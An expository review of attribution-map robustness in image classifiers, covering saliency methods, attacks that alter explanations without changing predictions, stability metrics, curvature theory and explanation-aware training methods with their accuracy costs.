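# Trade-offs between attribution robustness, classification accuracy and training cost in image classifiers

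## What does it mean for an explanation to be robust?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes the scores using a very large number of learned parameters, and inspecting them does not show why it classified a given photograph as a windflower. Attribution maps, also called saliency maps, are among the most widely used ways to partly explain a prediction. They give each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's output, and these numbers are usually displayed as a heatmap.

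Attribution robustness means that an attribution map changes little when the image changes slightly and the predicted class stays the same. This matters because people act on these maps. For example, a doctor whose software classifies a tissue image as malignant may want to know which part of the tissue drove the result, and may choose a biopsy site accordingly. If a second image that the doctor cannot tell from the first is also classified as malignant, but its map highlights a different part of the tissue, the explanation is not robust.

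### Three attribution methods

The simplest map comes from calculus. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, begin their tutorial with a linear model, y = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ, in which the coefficient θᵢ is exactly the amount by which the output moves when input i moves by one unit. A deep network has no such fixed coefficients, but it does have a gradient: for every pixel, the rate at which the class score changes as that pixel alone changes. The vanilla-gradient map is the size of this rate,

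map(x) = |∂S(x)/∂x|,

where S is the score of the predicted class. (Some researchers keep the sign.) One pass forward through the network and one pass backward yield the rates for all pixels at once.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, and the score can be flat there even though the pixel mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The rise is over by x = 1, however, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the input gets no credit at all. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (for photographs, typically a black image) to the actual image x:

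IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the network's output. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½. The factor in front of the integral is 2, so the input receives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. Integrated Gradients needs more computation than the vanilla gradient because a program has to approximate the integral by a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 evaluations per map.

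Grad-CAM works with regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each grid Aₖ, which gives that grid a weight, and then add up the weighted grids:

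wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The resulting map is as coarse as the grids, which have 14 × 14 cells in VGG, an older convolutional network. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map can highlight the cat but is too coarse to show whether the stripes led the network to predict "tiger cat".

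### A different map for the same class

How easily maps can change became clear with Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They search for a perturbation δ, a small change to the pixel values, that solves the following problem:

maximise D(map(x), map(x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, with the same predicted class for x and x + δ.

D measures how different two maps are, and ε caps the change to any one pixel. A common cap is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is barely visible. The attack takes 300 small steps. At each step, it computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase D, changes every pixel by a fixed amount in that direction, and cuts back any total change that exceeds ε. It then returns the image with the largest D among those whose predicted class stayed the same.

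The choice of D determines how the attack changes the map. The attack can lower the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, or shift the map's centre of mass as far as possible. It can also raise the scores inside a region the attacker picks. Ghorbani and colleagues used this last version to move the map of a correctly classified trailer truck onto the cloud above it. They attacked the vanilla gradient, Integrated Gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark collection. Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate, but none of the three withstood the attack.

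Ghorbani and colleagues think the maps change because of the network, not because the attribution methods are broken, and I agree. The gradient map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the perturbed one. The two sensitivities differ because the function that the network computes is strongly curved. If the problem lies in the network, a better way of drawing maps will not remove it, and the obvious remedy is to train the network differently.

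*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a photograph of a windflower to show that an attack can change a network's explanation without changing its classification. An ordinarily trained network classed both the original and the perturbed photograph as a windflower, but only one (0.1%) of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in its Integrated Gradients map was still among the top 1,000 after the attack. Two networks whose training loss also penalised changes in the map, an approach called explanation-aware training, kept 58.8% and 60.1% of their top pixels. The windflower is a somewhat extreme case. Over all correctly classified test images, the ordinary network kept 8.1% on average and the other two kept 64.7% and 66.3%.

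### Measuring the change

The percentages for the windflower are values of top-k intersection, the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top k after the perturbation. A map of nine pixels, labelled a to i and read row by row from a 3 × 3 image, is enough to work it out:

| Pixel | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
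| Score after | 4 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

With k = 3, the top pixels are a, b and d before the perturbation and c, b and f after it. Only b is in both sets, so the top-3 intersection is 1/3, or 33%. With k = 5, the sets share b and e, so the intersection is 40%. The result therefore depends on k. It also depends on the size of the image, since two unrelated maps will share some top pixels by chance.

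Kendall's rank correlation uses the order of all the pixels. For every pair, it checks whether the pixel that scored higher before still scores higher after. The correlation is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that reversed it, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical order. The nine pixels form 36 pairs, of which 17 keep their order and 19 reverse it, so the correlation is −2/36, or about −0.06, which means the two orders are almost unrelated.

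For the windflower, Kendall's correlation was 0.26 with the ordinary network and 0.67 and 0.70 with the other two. A value of 0.26 means that about 63% of pairs kept their order, even though the top 1,000 pixels had almost entirely changed. The same attack can therefore look rather different depending on the measure. Ghorbani and colleagues had used another rank correlation, Spearman's. Chen and colleagues dropped it because, on their images of flowers and traffic signs, it was often high for maps that did not look alike.

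Ranks ignore how large the scores are. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, use a measure that takes the scores into account, attribution sensitivity, or R. They treat a map as a vector, a list of numbers with a length and a direction, and divide it by its length. R is the largest distance that an attack can create between the resulting vectors, minus a small penalty:

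R = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( ‖m/‖m‖ − m′/‖m′‖‖ − γ‖l − l′‖ )

Here m and m′ are the maps before and after the perturbation, and l and l′ are the logarithms of the class probabilities. Without the penalty, R is the distance between two vectors of length 1. If the angle between them is α, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos α = 4 sin²(α/2), so R = 2 sin(α/2) and depends only on the angle. It is 0 if the maps point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The nine-pixel maps above are about 38 degrees apart, a distance of 0.65.

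Published values are easier to read as angles. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-size images. Ordinary training gave an R of 0.61, or about 35 degrees between the maps. Training with a larger learning rate (bigger steps in each update) gave 0.10, or about 6 degrees. The reported spreads are wide, ±0.5 and ±0.2, so individual images may differ considerably from these angles. Comparing R across attribution methods also needs care, because maps without negative scores, such as Grad-CAM maps, can never differ by more than a right angle, which limits their R to 1.41.

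The penalty is meant to discourage perturbations that change the prediction, but its weight γ is only 0.0001, so a shift of 10 in the log-probabilities lowers the result by 0.001. The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues requires the predicted class to stay the same, while R only weakly favors this.

Dividing attribution maps by their length before comparing them prevents the scale of a network's class scores from affecting its measured robustness. For example, dividing all the class scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, and every heatmap too, because display software rescales the colours. But the gradients of the class scores become 100 times smaller, and so does the plain distance between the maps of an image and its perturbed copy. Without normalisation, the network would therefore look 100 times more stable. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise by dividing each attribution score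 by the sum of all the scores in the map. Top-k intersection and Kendall's correlation don't need normalised maps because they depend only on the order of the scores.

### Worst-case and random perturbations

All the figures so far come from attacks, which deliberately search for a harmful perturbation. Random noise is a milder test. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average, for all three of their attribution methods. This seems nearly as bad as the result of an attack, but the overall shape of the maps survived the noise, while the attacks visibly shifted it. Random noise is the better guide to how an imperfect camera might affect an explanation, while attacks better show what an adversary might do or how bad the worst case can be.

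No attack is certain to find the worst perturbation, and a weak attack makes any network look stable. Chen and colleagues noticed that repeated runs of the same attack gave different results on their graphics processors, so they attacked each image three times and kept the lowest correlation. The number of attack steps also varies between papers. Ghorbani and colleagues used 300, Chen and colleagues used 100 for their flower images, and Mehrpanah and colleagues used 10 for their gradient maps. A reported robustness score is therefore best read as robustness against the particular attack used.

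### Robust predictions and robust explanations

Ordinary adversarial attacks, which predate attacks on explanations, perturb an image to change its predicted class, regardless of the effect on the attribution map. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after such an attack.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which Nielsen and colleagues write as a problem with two levels:

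minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner level chooses the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L, the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. The outer level adjusts the parameters θ so that the network still gives the correct label y. In practice, the program perturbs each batch of training images to increase the loss, then updates the network on the perturbed copies. The formula does not include the attribution map.

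The two kinds of robustness are nonetheless connected. Singh, Kumari and colleagues point out in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* that if the scores in a map add up to the class score, the class score cannot change by more than the total change in the map. But the map can change while the class score stays the same, as when a two-pixel map goes from (5, −3) to (−3, 5) and its sum remains 2. For 1,000 small images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and described the two as orthogonal.

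Singh and colleagues measured both kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and their own explanation-aware method, ART:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.26% | 0% | 40.25% | 0.49 |
| Adversarial | 87.32% | 44.07% | 69.00% | 0.72 |
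| ART | 89.84% | 37.58% | 92.90% | 0.92 |

The adversarially trained network resists attacks on its predictions better than the ART network does, but its attribution maps are much less stable. Robust accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of how robust a network's explanations are.

The table leaves out training cost, the computation used to train the model, which includes the passes through the network for each update, the number of updates, the memory they need and the search for good settings. Unlike ordinary training, ART runs three attack steps before every update. It also lowers clean accuracy by 5.4 points and raises top-k intersection by almost 53 points. How much does improving robustness, accuracy or training cost worsen the other two, and does it have to?

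## Why would a more stable explanation cost accuracy?

If strong curvature makes attribution maps unstable, training a network to compute a less curved function should make the maps more stable. But a network also needs curvature to separate classes that no straight boundary can separate, so reducing it may cause more classification errors.

### Curvature limits how far a map can move

For a gradient map that keeps its signs, the link to curvature is simple calculus. The Hessian H of the class score is a square table with one row and one column per pixel. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes as pixel j changes. For a small perturbation δ,

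map(x + δ) ≈ map(x) + Hδ

Because the table H is symmetric, it has perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which it multiplies δ by a number, the eigenvalue. The perturbation of a given length that moves the map most points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue (ignoring signs), so the map moves by at most that eigenvalue times ‖δ‖. For example, if an image has two pixels, a and b, and its score is 5a² + ½b², the eigenvalues are 10 and 1. Raising a by 0.01 moves the map by 0.1, while raising b by the same amount moves it by 0.01. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue in their theory of attribution robustness.

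The approximation holds only for short perturbations, and invisible perturbations can be long. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length about 12, and the Hessian can change a lot over that distance. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the approximation by adding up the Hessian's effect along a path from the image to its perturbed copy. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, the map can change by at most H* times the path's length.

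What determines the size of the Hessian? Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, work this out for a network with a single unit, f(x) = h(w·x), where w holds the weights and h is a smooth activation function. Its gradient map is h′(w·x)w. A perturbation from x to x′ therefore changes the map by [h′(w·x′) − h′(w·x)]w. The difference in brackets is at most the largest value of |h″| times |w·(x′ − x)|, and |w·(x′ − x)| is at most ‖w‖‖x′ − x‖. Together these steps give

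‖map(x′) − map(x)‖ ≤ max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Halving the activation's curvature halves the bound, and halving the weights cuts it to a quarter. For Integrated Gradients with baseline u, the corresponding bound is

(max|h′| · ‖w‖ + ½ max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − u‖) · ‖x′ − x‖

The first term remains even if the curvature is zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from its baseline value, so the attribution map of a linear model still changes when the image changes.

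The single-unit bound is limited because every gradient map of this network is a multiple of w, so a perturbation can scale the whole map but cannot rearrange it. If h is increasing, the length-normalised map and the pixel ranking never change, and attribution sensitivity and top-k intersection would both show perfect stability regardless of the bound.

An attribution map can change shape even in a model with only two units. Dombrowski and colleagues give the two-pixel example ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x), where w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (0.71, −0.71). The gradient is w₁ where only the first unit is active and w₂ where only the second is. An image can move from one region to the other while its score stays constant, and its map then turns by 90 degrees. If the score is 0.1, a perturbation of length just over 0.14 is enough to cause this change.

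### The geometric bound and softplus

In two dimensions, the images with a given class score form a contour line, like a line of equal height on a hiking map. With more pixels, they form a surface. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, so an attack that keeps the score constant moves along the surface, and the map turns as the surface bends. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turn this picture into a theorem:

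‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ κ · d(x, x′) ≤ βC · d(x, x′)

Here n is the gradient divided by its length, κ is the surface's maximum curvature near x, d is the length of the shortest path along the surface between two images, and C depends on the weights. On a strongly curved surface, d can be much larger than the straight-line distance, so two images that look the same may have very different maps.

The parameter β belongs to the activation function softplus, a smooth version of ReLU:

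softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

The second derivative of softplus is largest at z = 0, where it equals β/4. This maximum is 2.5 for β = 10 and 0.25 for β = 1. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0.

The proof bounds the Hessian by β times a constant that depends on the weights, divides by the length of the gradient to get the curvature of the surface, and adds up the curvature along the path. Where the score is almost flat, the gradient is so short that even a small Hessian can turn the map a long way. The theorem therefore requires a minimum gradient length.

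A low β does not guarantee stable maps, because the weights can compensate for it. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) show that a network with β = 10 gives the same predictions and maps as one with β = 1 whose first-layer weights and hidden-layer biases are ten times larger and whose last-layer weights are ten times smaller. But when they trained networks from scratch with different values of β, the weights did not compensate, and a lower β did give more stable maps.

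As β approaches zero, softplus flattens into a straight line, and the network becomes a linear classifier that can't separate classes that need a curved boundary. Accuracy can suffer before β gets that low because softplus returns 0.69/β for an input of zero, and this offset grows with depth. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that n softplus functions in a row return log(n + 1)/β, so with β = 0.1 and 50 layers, an input of zero comes out as 39. Subtracting log(2)/β from each softplus keeps the output at zero without changing the curvature, so smoothness itself doesn't cause the accuracy lost to this drift.

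Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) leave the trained network unchanged and replace ReLU with softplus only when computing the attribution maps, so the predictions and accuracy stay the same. However, the maps then describe a smoothed copy of the network rather than the network that made the prediction.

### What a curvature limit does to the margin

A small example, which is only an illustration, shows how limiting the classifier's own curvature can cause mistakes. Suppose that images have one pixel and that a positive score means class A and a negative score class B. Images with brightness 0 and 1 belong to A, and the image halfway between them, at 0.5, belongs to B. For a margin of m, the score must be +m, −m and +m at these three points. If neighbouring points are a distance d apart, the average slope is −2m/d over the first gap and +2m/d over the second. A smooth score must then have a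 second derivative of 4m/d² somewhere. If the second derivative may not exceed K,

m ≤ Kd²/4

With d = 0.5 and K = 8, the margin is at most 0.5. If the score is the log-odds, the classifier cannot be more than 62% confident about all three images at once. Halving the spacing cuts the largest possible margin to a quarter.

Accuracy can fall even though a small positive margin is still a correct prediction, because training minimises the total loss rather than the number of mistakes. Take the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and the same limit of K = 8. Equal margins of 0.5 classify all three images correctly and give a total loss of 1.42. The lowest possible loss under this limit is 1.32, but it requires margins of 1.06 for the two A images and −0.06 for the B image, which misclassifies B. The lowest-loss function classifies all three images correctly only if K is about 8.8 or more.

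This trade-off between margin and curvature disappears if the classes do not interleave. If A is at 0 and B is at 0.5 and 1, a linear function separates them, and making it steeper gives any margin without adding curvature. In real images, limiting curvature also limits the margin along any straight line through pixel space that meets A, then B, then A again.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) suggests that greater sensitivity helps a classifier distinguish similar classes, such as breeds of dog, but also lets smaller perturbations change its prediction. Such sensitivity requires a steep function, but steepness alone doesn't make a gradient map unstable, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. Separating similar classes therefore makes explanations less stable only if it requires curvature.

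### Costs that come from the training method

Explanation-aware training usually minimises the classification loss plus a penalty for unstable maps, weighted by λ. At the minimum of this sum, any small change in the parameters that lowers the classification loss raises the weighted penalty by at least as much. Unless the same parameters minimise both terms, the classification loss ends up higher than it would be without the penalty.

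A larger network may have parameters that make both terms small, so how much accuracy drops depends on the model as well as the data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a similar result for predictions, from a 2016 analysis. Classifiers in that analysis were vulnerable to attacks because the class of models was too limited, and a richer class removed the vulnerability. The optimiser also matters. When Chen and colleagues stopped training, their attribution penalty was still much larger than the classification loss, and they suspected that current optimisation techniques had not minimised their objective effectively. The accuracy of such a network reflects where training stopped, which may be well short of the best compromise.

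Adversarial training can lower accuracy for a different reason. In the version that Bhusal and colleagues use, the network never trains on clean images, and its accuracy on them fell on all three datasets. Large perturbations can also create contradictory labels. If the brightness in the example above may change by 0.3, an image at 0.25 is a permitted copy of both the A image at 0 and the B image at 0.5, so training labels it both A and B. This conflict does not involve attribution maps, and a method that computes its classification loss on clean images avoids it.

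### What the theory of robust predictions proves

Most of the theory on robustness and accuracy is about predictions. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Singh and colleagues has a robust error of 55.93%, which is the sum of 12.68% natural error and 43.25% boundary error.

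The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not prove that one part must rise when the other falls. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on each part, the tightest that holds for all data distributions and all classifiers. Their training method, TRADES, follows from these bounds. One term of its loss rewards accuracy on clean images, and the other pushes the decision boundary away from the data. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the second term pulls the outputs for a clean image and its perturbed copy together even if the clean image is misclassified. Some of the training therefore goes into making mistakes more stable.

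Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, studied the trade-off and the features that networks learn. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* mentions a proof from about the same time that the trade-off exists in a simple setting. An invented dataset illustrates how the trade-off can arise. Each image has a label of +1 or −1. One strong pixel equals the label in 95% of images, and a hundred weak pixels each equal 0.3 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

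| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy when every pixel may change by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the weak pixels | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong pixel | 95% | 95% |

A classifier that averages the weak pixels is more accurate but less robust than one that uses the strong pixel. The average is almost always right, but an attacker can reverse its sign by shifting it by 0.6, from 0.3 to −0.3. The same change cannot reverse the sign of the strong pixel, which is wrong more often.

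This conflict does not extend to the gradient maps. Both classifiers are linear, so each one's gradient map is the same for every image and its attribution sensitivity is exactly 0. A proof that making predictions robust reduces accuracy therefore doesn't show that making explanations robust does too. A classifier can also have stable predictions but unstable explanations. For example, a one-pixel classifier with the score 10 + sin(20x) never changes its prediction, because the score is always positive, but its gradient changes sign each time x increases by about 0.16.

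Even for predictions, whether robustness conflicts with accuracy depends on the data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* shows that, in its setting, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy no matter how large the perturbations used in training are.

Chen and colleagues prove a link between the two kinds of robustness for one-layer networks. In these networks, their attribution objective coincides with adversarial training and with soft-margin training, a classical way to fit linear classifiers. The worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that hurts the prediction, so the pixels' contributions all have the same sign and cannot cancel out. But these are contributions to the change in the loss, which can be large even when the gradient map of the score does not change. The theorem therefore does not show that the accuracy trade-off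 applies to gradient maps.

### Can less curvature improve accuracy?

A curvature penalty could also improve accuracy, because it is a regulariser that discourages the network from bending its score around individual training images. Suppose someone mislabelled the middle image in the three-image example and it really belongs to A. The function with K = 8, which assigns all three images to A, is then correct, while a network without the limit would fit the wrong label and misclassify new images near 0.5. The limit can therefore remove a mistake or cause one, depending on whether the bend in the training data reflects a real pattern. With few training images, the two cases are harder to tell apart, and a network without the limit is more likely to fit a chance feature of the data.

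Some evidence fits this argument. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) prove that smaller weights lower the bound on the Hessian, and they test weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. Moderate weight decay improved both map stability and clean accuracy, while strong weight decay lowered accuracy. But weight decay was already known to improve accuracy, so the gain may not come from the lower curvature. Penalizing the Hessian directly is a cleaner test. In softplus networks without weight decay, this reduced the Hessian's size from 504 to 8.5 while accuracy stayed within 0.2 points. Most of the curvature was apparently unnecessary for classifying these images, but removing it did not improve accuracy either.

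These networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, and the perturbations were random noise, so the experiment does not test whether the penalty helps when data are scarce. On the much smaller Imagenette, an explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy of the methods Mehrpanah and colleagues compared, which is consistent with the argument.

### When is the cost unavoidable?

The bound m ≤ Kd²/4 holds for every smooth score, so even a larger network or a better optimiser cannot exceed it. If correctly labelled classes interleave closely and the training method limits curvature everywhere, the margin has to shrink. A tight enough limit on curvature also makes the classifier mislabel some images it would otherwise get right.

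However, stable maps require low curvature only within reach of the perturbations. If the brightness in the three-image example may change by 0.1, the images can move within the ranges 0 to 0.1, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 1. A flexible network could compute a straight line on each range and bend sharply in the gaps. It would classify all three images correctly, and their gradient maps would not change under these perturbations. This stops working at perturbations above 0.25, because the ranges then overlap and a single straight line would have to cover all three images.

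With the common perturbation limit of 8 out of 255, two classes would overlap only if an image from one differed from an image from the other by no more than 16 in every colour value of every pixel. That should be rare for photographs of different objects. A harder problem is that new images also fall into the gaps between training images, and researchers cannot tell from a limited training set where the score's slope can change without making the maps unstable. Much of the accuracy lost at such small perturbations therefore probably comes from the training method or from too little data. Researchers can check this by enlarging the network, computing the classification loss on clean images and tuning the penalty's weight. If accuracy recovers while the maps stay equally stable, stability did not require the drop in accuracy.

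## How are classifiers trained for stable explanations, and what accuracy did they give up?

The five explanation-aware methods below date from 2019 and 2020 and differ mainly in how they penalise unstable attribution maps. Some compare the maps of an image and its perturbed copy. Others penalise a quantity that is easier to compute, which should indirectly keep the maps stable.

### Penalising the change in the map

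The objective that Chen and colleagues call Robust Attribution Regularization is

minimise over θ the average of [ ℓ(x) + λ · max over x′ of s(IG(x, x′)) ]

Here ℓ(x) is the classification loss, and x′ is any image whose pixels all lie within ε of those of x. IG(x, x′) is an Integrated Gradients map. Such maps are usually computed for the class score along a path that starts at a black image, but this one is computed for the loss along a path that starts at the original image. Each pixel's score is therefore its contribution to the change in the loss between x and x′. The function s turns these scores into a single number. In the IG-NORM version, s is the 1-norm, the sum of the scores' absolute values.

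As in adversarial training, an attack comes before each update, but here it searches for an x′ that makes the penalty large. Both steps approximate the integral by a sum, with 50 terms in the update and at most 10 in the attack. Chen and colleagues varied the number of terms in the update from 10 to 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Top-k intersection ranged from 59.7% to 71.4% with no steady trend, while clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points.

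The penalty can differ from the change a user would see in the map. Suppose the function is f(a, b) = ab and the image moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). With a black baseline, the Integrated Gradients map goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), so each pixel gains 0.5. The penalty uses the path from the image to its perturbed copy, which changes only b, so IG(x, x′) is (0, 1). Both changes add up to 1, as completeness requires, but they divide that total differently between the pixels. A low penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the usual map is stable, although the results below suggest that it helps.

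### Why a plain sum gives adversarial training

Now let s be the plain sum of the scores, signs included, and set λ = 1. By completeness, the scores add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so the objective for one image becomes

ℓ(x) + max over x′ of [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = max over x′ of ℓ(x′)

The term ℓ(x) does not depend on x′ and cancels, leaving the inner level of ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore a special case of Robust Attribution Regularization.

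Adversarial training is a weak special case of training for stable explanations because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose that in one perturbed copy of an image, two pixels contribute +0.3 and +0.1 to the change in the loss, and in another copy they contribute +3 and −3. The sums are 0.4 and 0, while the 1-norms are 0.4 and 6. Adversarial training would update the network on the first copy because its loss is higher. IG-NORM would use the second because its contributions are much larger, even though they leave the loss unchanged.

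The 1-norm is never smaller than the sum. With λ = 1, the IG-NORM objective is therefore at least as large as the worst-case loss, so minimising it also limits the loss that adversarial training minimises. This explains why the IG-NORM network had a robust accuracy of 81% on MNIST even though its classification loss used only clean images. For the same reason, IG-NORM may also lose some clean accuracy, as adversarial training does.

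Chen and colleagues also tried a combination, IG-SUM-NORM, which trains the classifier to minimise the maximum of ℓ(x′) + μ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ over x′. Here the classification loss ℓ is computed on the perturbed image x′, and setting μ to zero gives adversarial training.

### Making the map resemble the image

ART, the method of Singh and colleagues, never compares two maps. Its derivation starts from the change in the gradient map g and adds and subtracts the images themselves:

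g(x + δ) − g(x) = [g(x + δ) − (x + δ)] − [g(x) − x] + δ

Each bracket is the difference between a gradient map and the image it was computed from. If the length of this difference is at most G for every allowed perturbation δ, the map can change by at most 2G plus the length of δ. Training the network so that its gradient maps look like its input images therefore makes the maps stable.

This condition is much stricter than stability requires. A linear classifier's gradient map is perfectly stable because it is the same for all inputs, but one map cannot resemble every image, so the gap is large and the bound is useless.

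The loss that ART minimises is also some way from the bound. Gradients and pixel values have different scales, so Singh and colleagues replaced the distance with the cosine distance d, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between map and image. They also brought in g′, the gradient map of the wrong class with the highest score:

L = log(1 + exp(d(g, x) − d(g′, x)))

If the maps for the correct class and the wrong class resemble the image equally, L is 0.69. If their cosine similarities to the image are 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, L falls to 0.51. Training perturbs each image to increase L, then minimises the classification loss plus 0.5 L on the perturbed copy. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, so the program uses softplus with β = 50 to compute L and ReLU for the classification loss.

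Singh and colleagues compared this loss with simpler ones on CIFAR-10:

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Top-k intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient map | 91.3% | 74.8% |
| Distance between map and image | 91.7% | 68.4% |
| Cosine distance between map and image | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ART | 89.8% | 92.9% |

Penalising the change directly gave less stable maps than the cosine penalties, perhaps because the direct penalty is harder to optimise. But it kept 1.5 points more accuracy than ART.

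Training the map to resemble the image may not suit some pictures. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, point out that it moves the map away from objects that are darker than their surroundings. Black pixels have a value of zero, so they add nothing to the match between map and image, whatever their gradient is. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, attribute ART's weak results on MNIST to this, since most MNIST pixels are black. In their tests, ART's top-k intersection on MNIST was 52%, the same as with adversarial training.

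### Treating pixels and classes differently

IG-NORM penalizes equal changes in attribution equally at important and unimportant pixels, and it uses attributions only for the correct class. Sarkar and colleagues designed two penalties to correct this.

One of them concerns the shape of the map. It rescales the Integrated Gradients map of the correct class so that the scores are positive and add up to 1, and does the same for the runner-up class, the wrong class with the highest probability. It then measures how far each map is from U, a map with the same score everywhere, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 for identical distributions:

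shape penalty = KL(U ‖ runner-up map) − KL(U ‖ correct-class map)

With four pixels, the map (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a divergence of 0.43. The penalty is −0.43 if this map belongs to the correct class and the runner-up's map is even, and +0.43 if the two maps are swapped. Training thus concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels and spreads out the runner-up's. Sarkar and colleagues justify this by noting that an object usually fills only a small part of an image. The penalty builds in an assumption about what a good explanation looks like and does not measure stability. A network that classifies by a texture covering the whole image would have to learn to classify in some other way.

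The other penalty depends on how a perturbation changes each pixel's score. If a pixel's score is A and the perturbation changes it by Δ, the pixel adds |Δ| to the penalty when Δ and A have opposite signs, and |AΔ| when they have the same sign. For a pixel with a score of 0.5, a drop of 0.2 adds 0.2 and a rise of 0.2 adds 0.1. For a pixel with a score of 0.1, the same rise adds 0.02, even though it could lift the pixel into the top k. The penalty therefore does more to keep important pixels from losing their scores than to stop unimportant pixels from overtaking them.

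Sarkar and colleagues approximate IG(x, x′) as the difference between two maps with a black baseline. This is correct only for the total, as the example of f(a, b) = ab shows. Their attack also leaves out the shape penalty to save computation, so it may not find the worst perturbation for the objective.

On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the shape penalty alone gave a top-k intersection of 78.8%, the change penalty alone gave 79.1%, and both together gave 81.5%. Clean accuracy was between 85.4% and 85.5% in all three cases.

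### A general form

Ivankay and colleagues showed that the earlier objectives fit two templates:

minimise the average of [ ℓ(x) + λ · max over x′ of D(S(x′), T(x)) ]

minimise the average of { max over x′ of [ ℓ(x′) + λ · D(S(x′), T(x)) ] }

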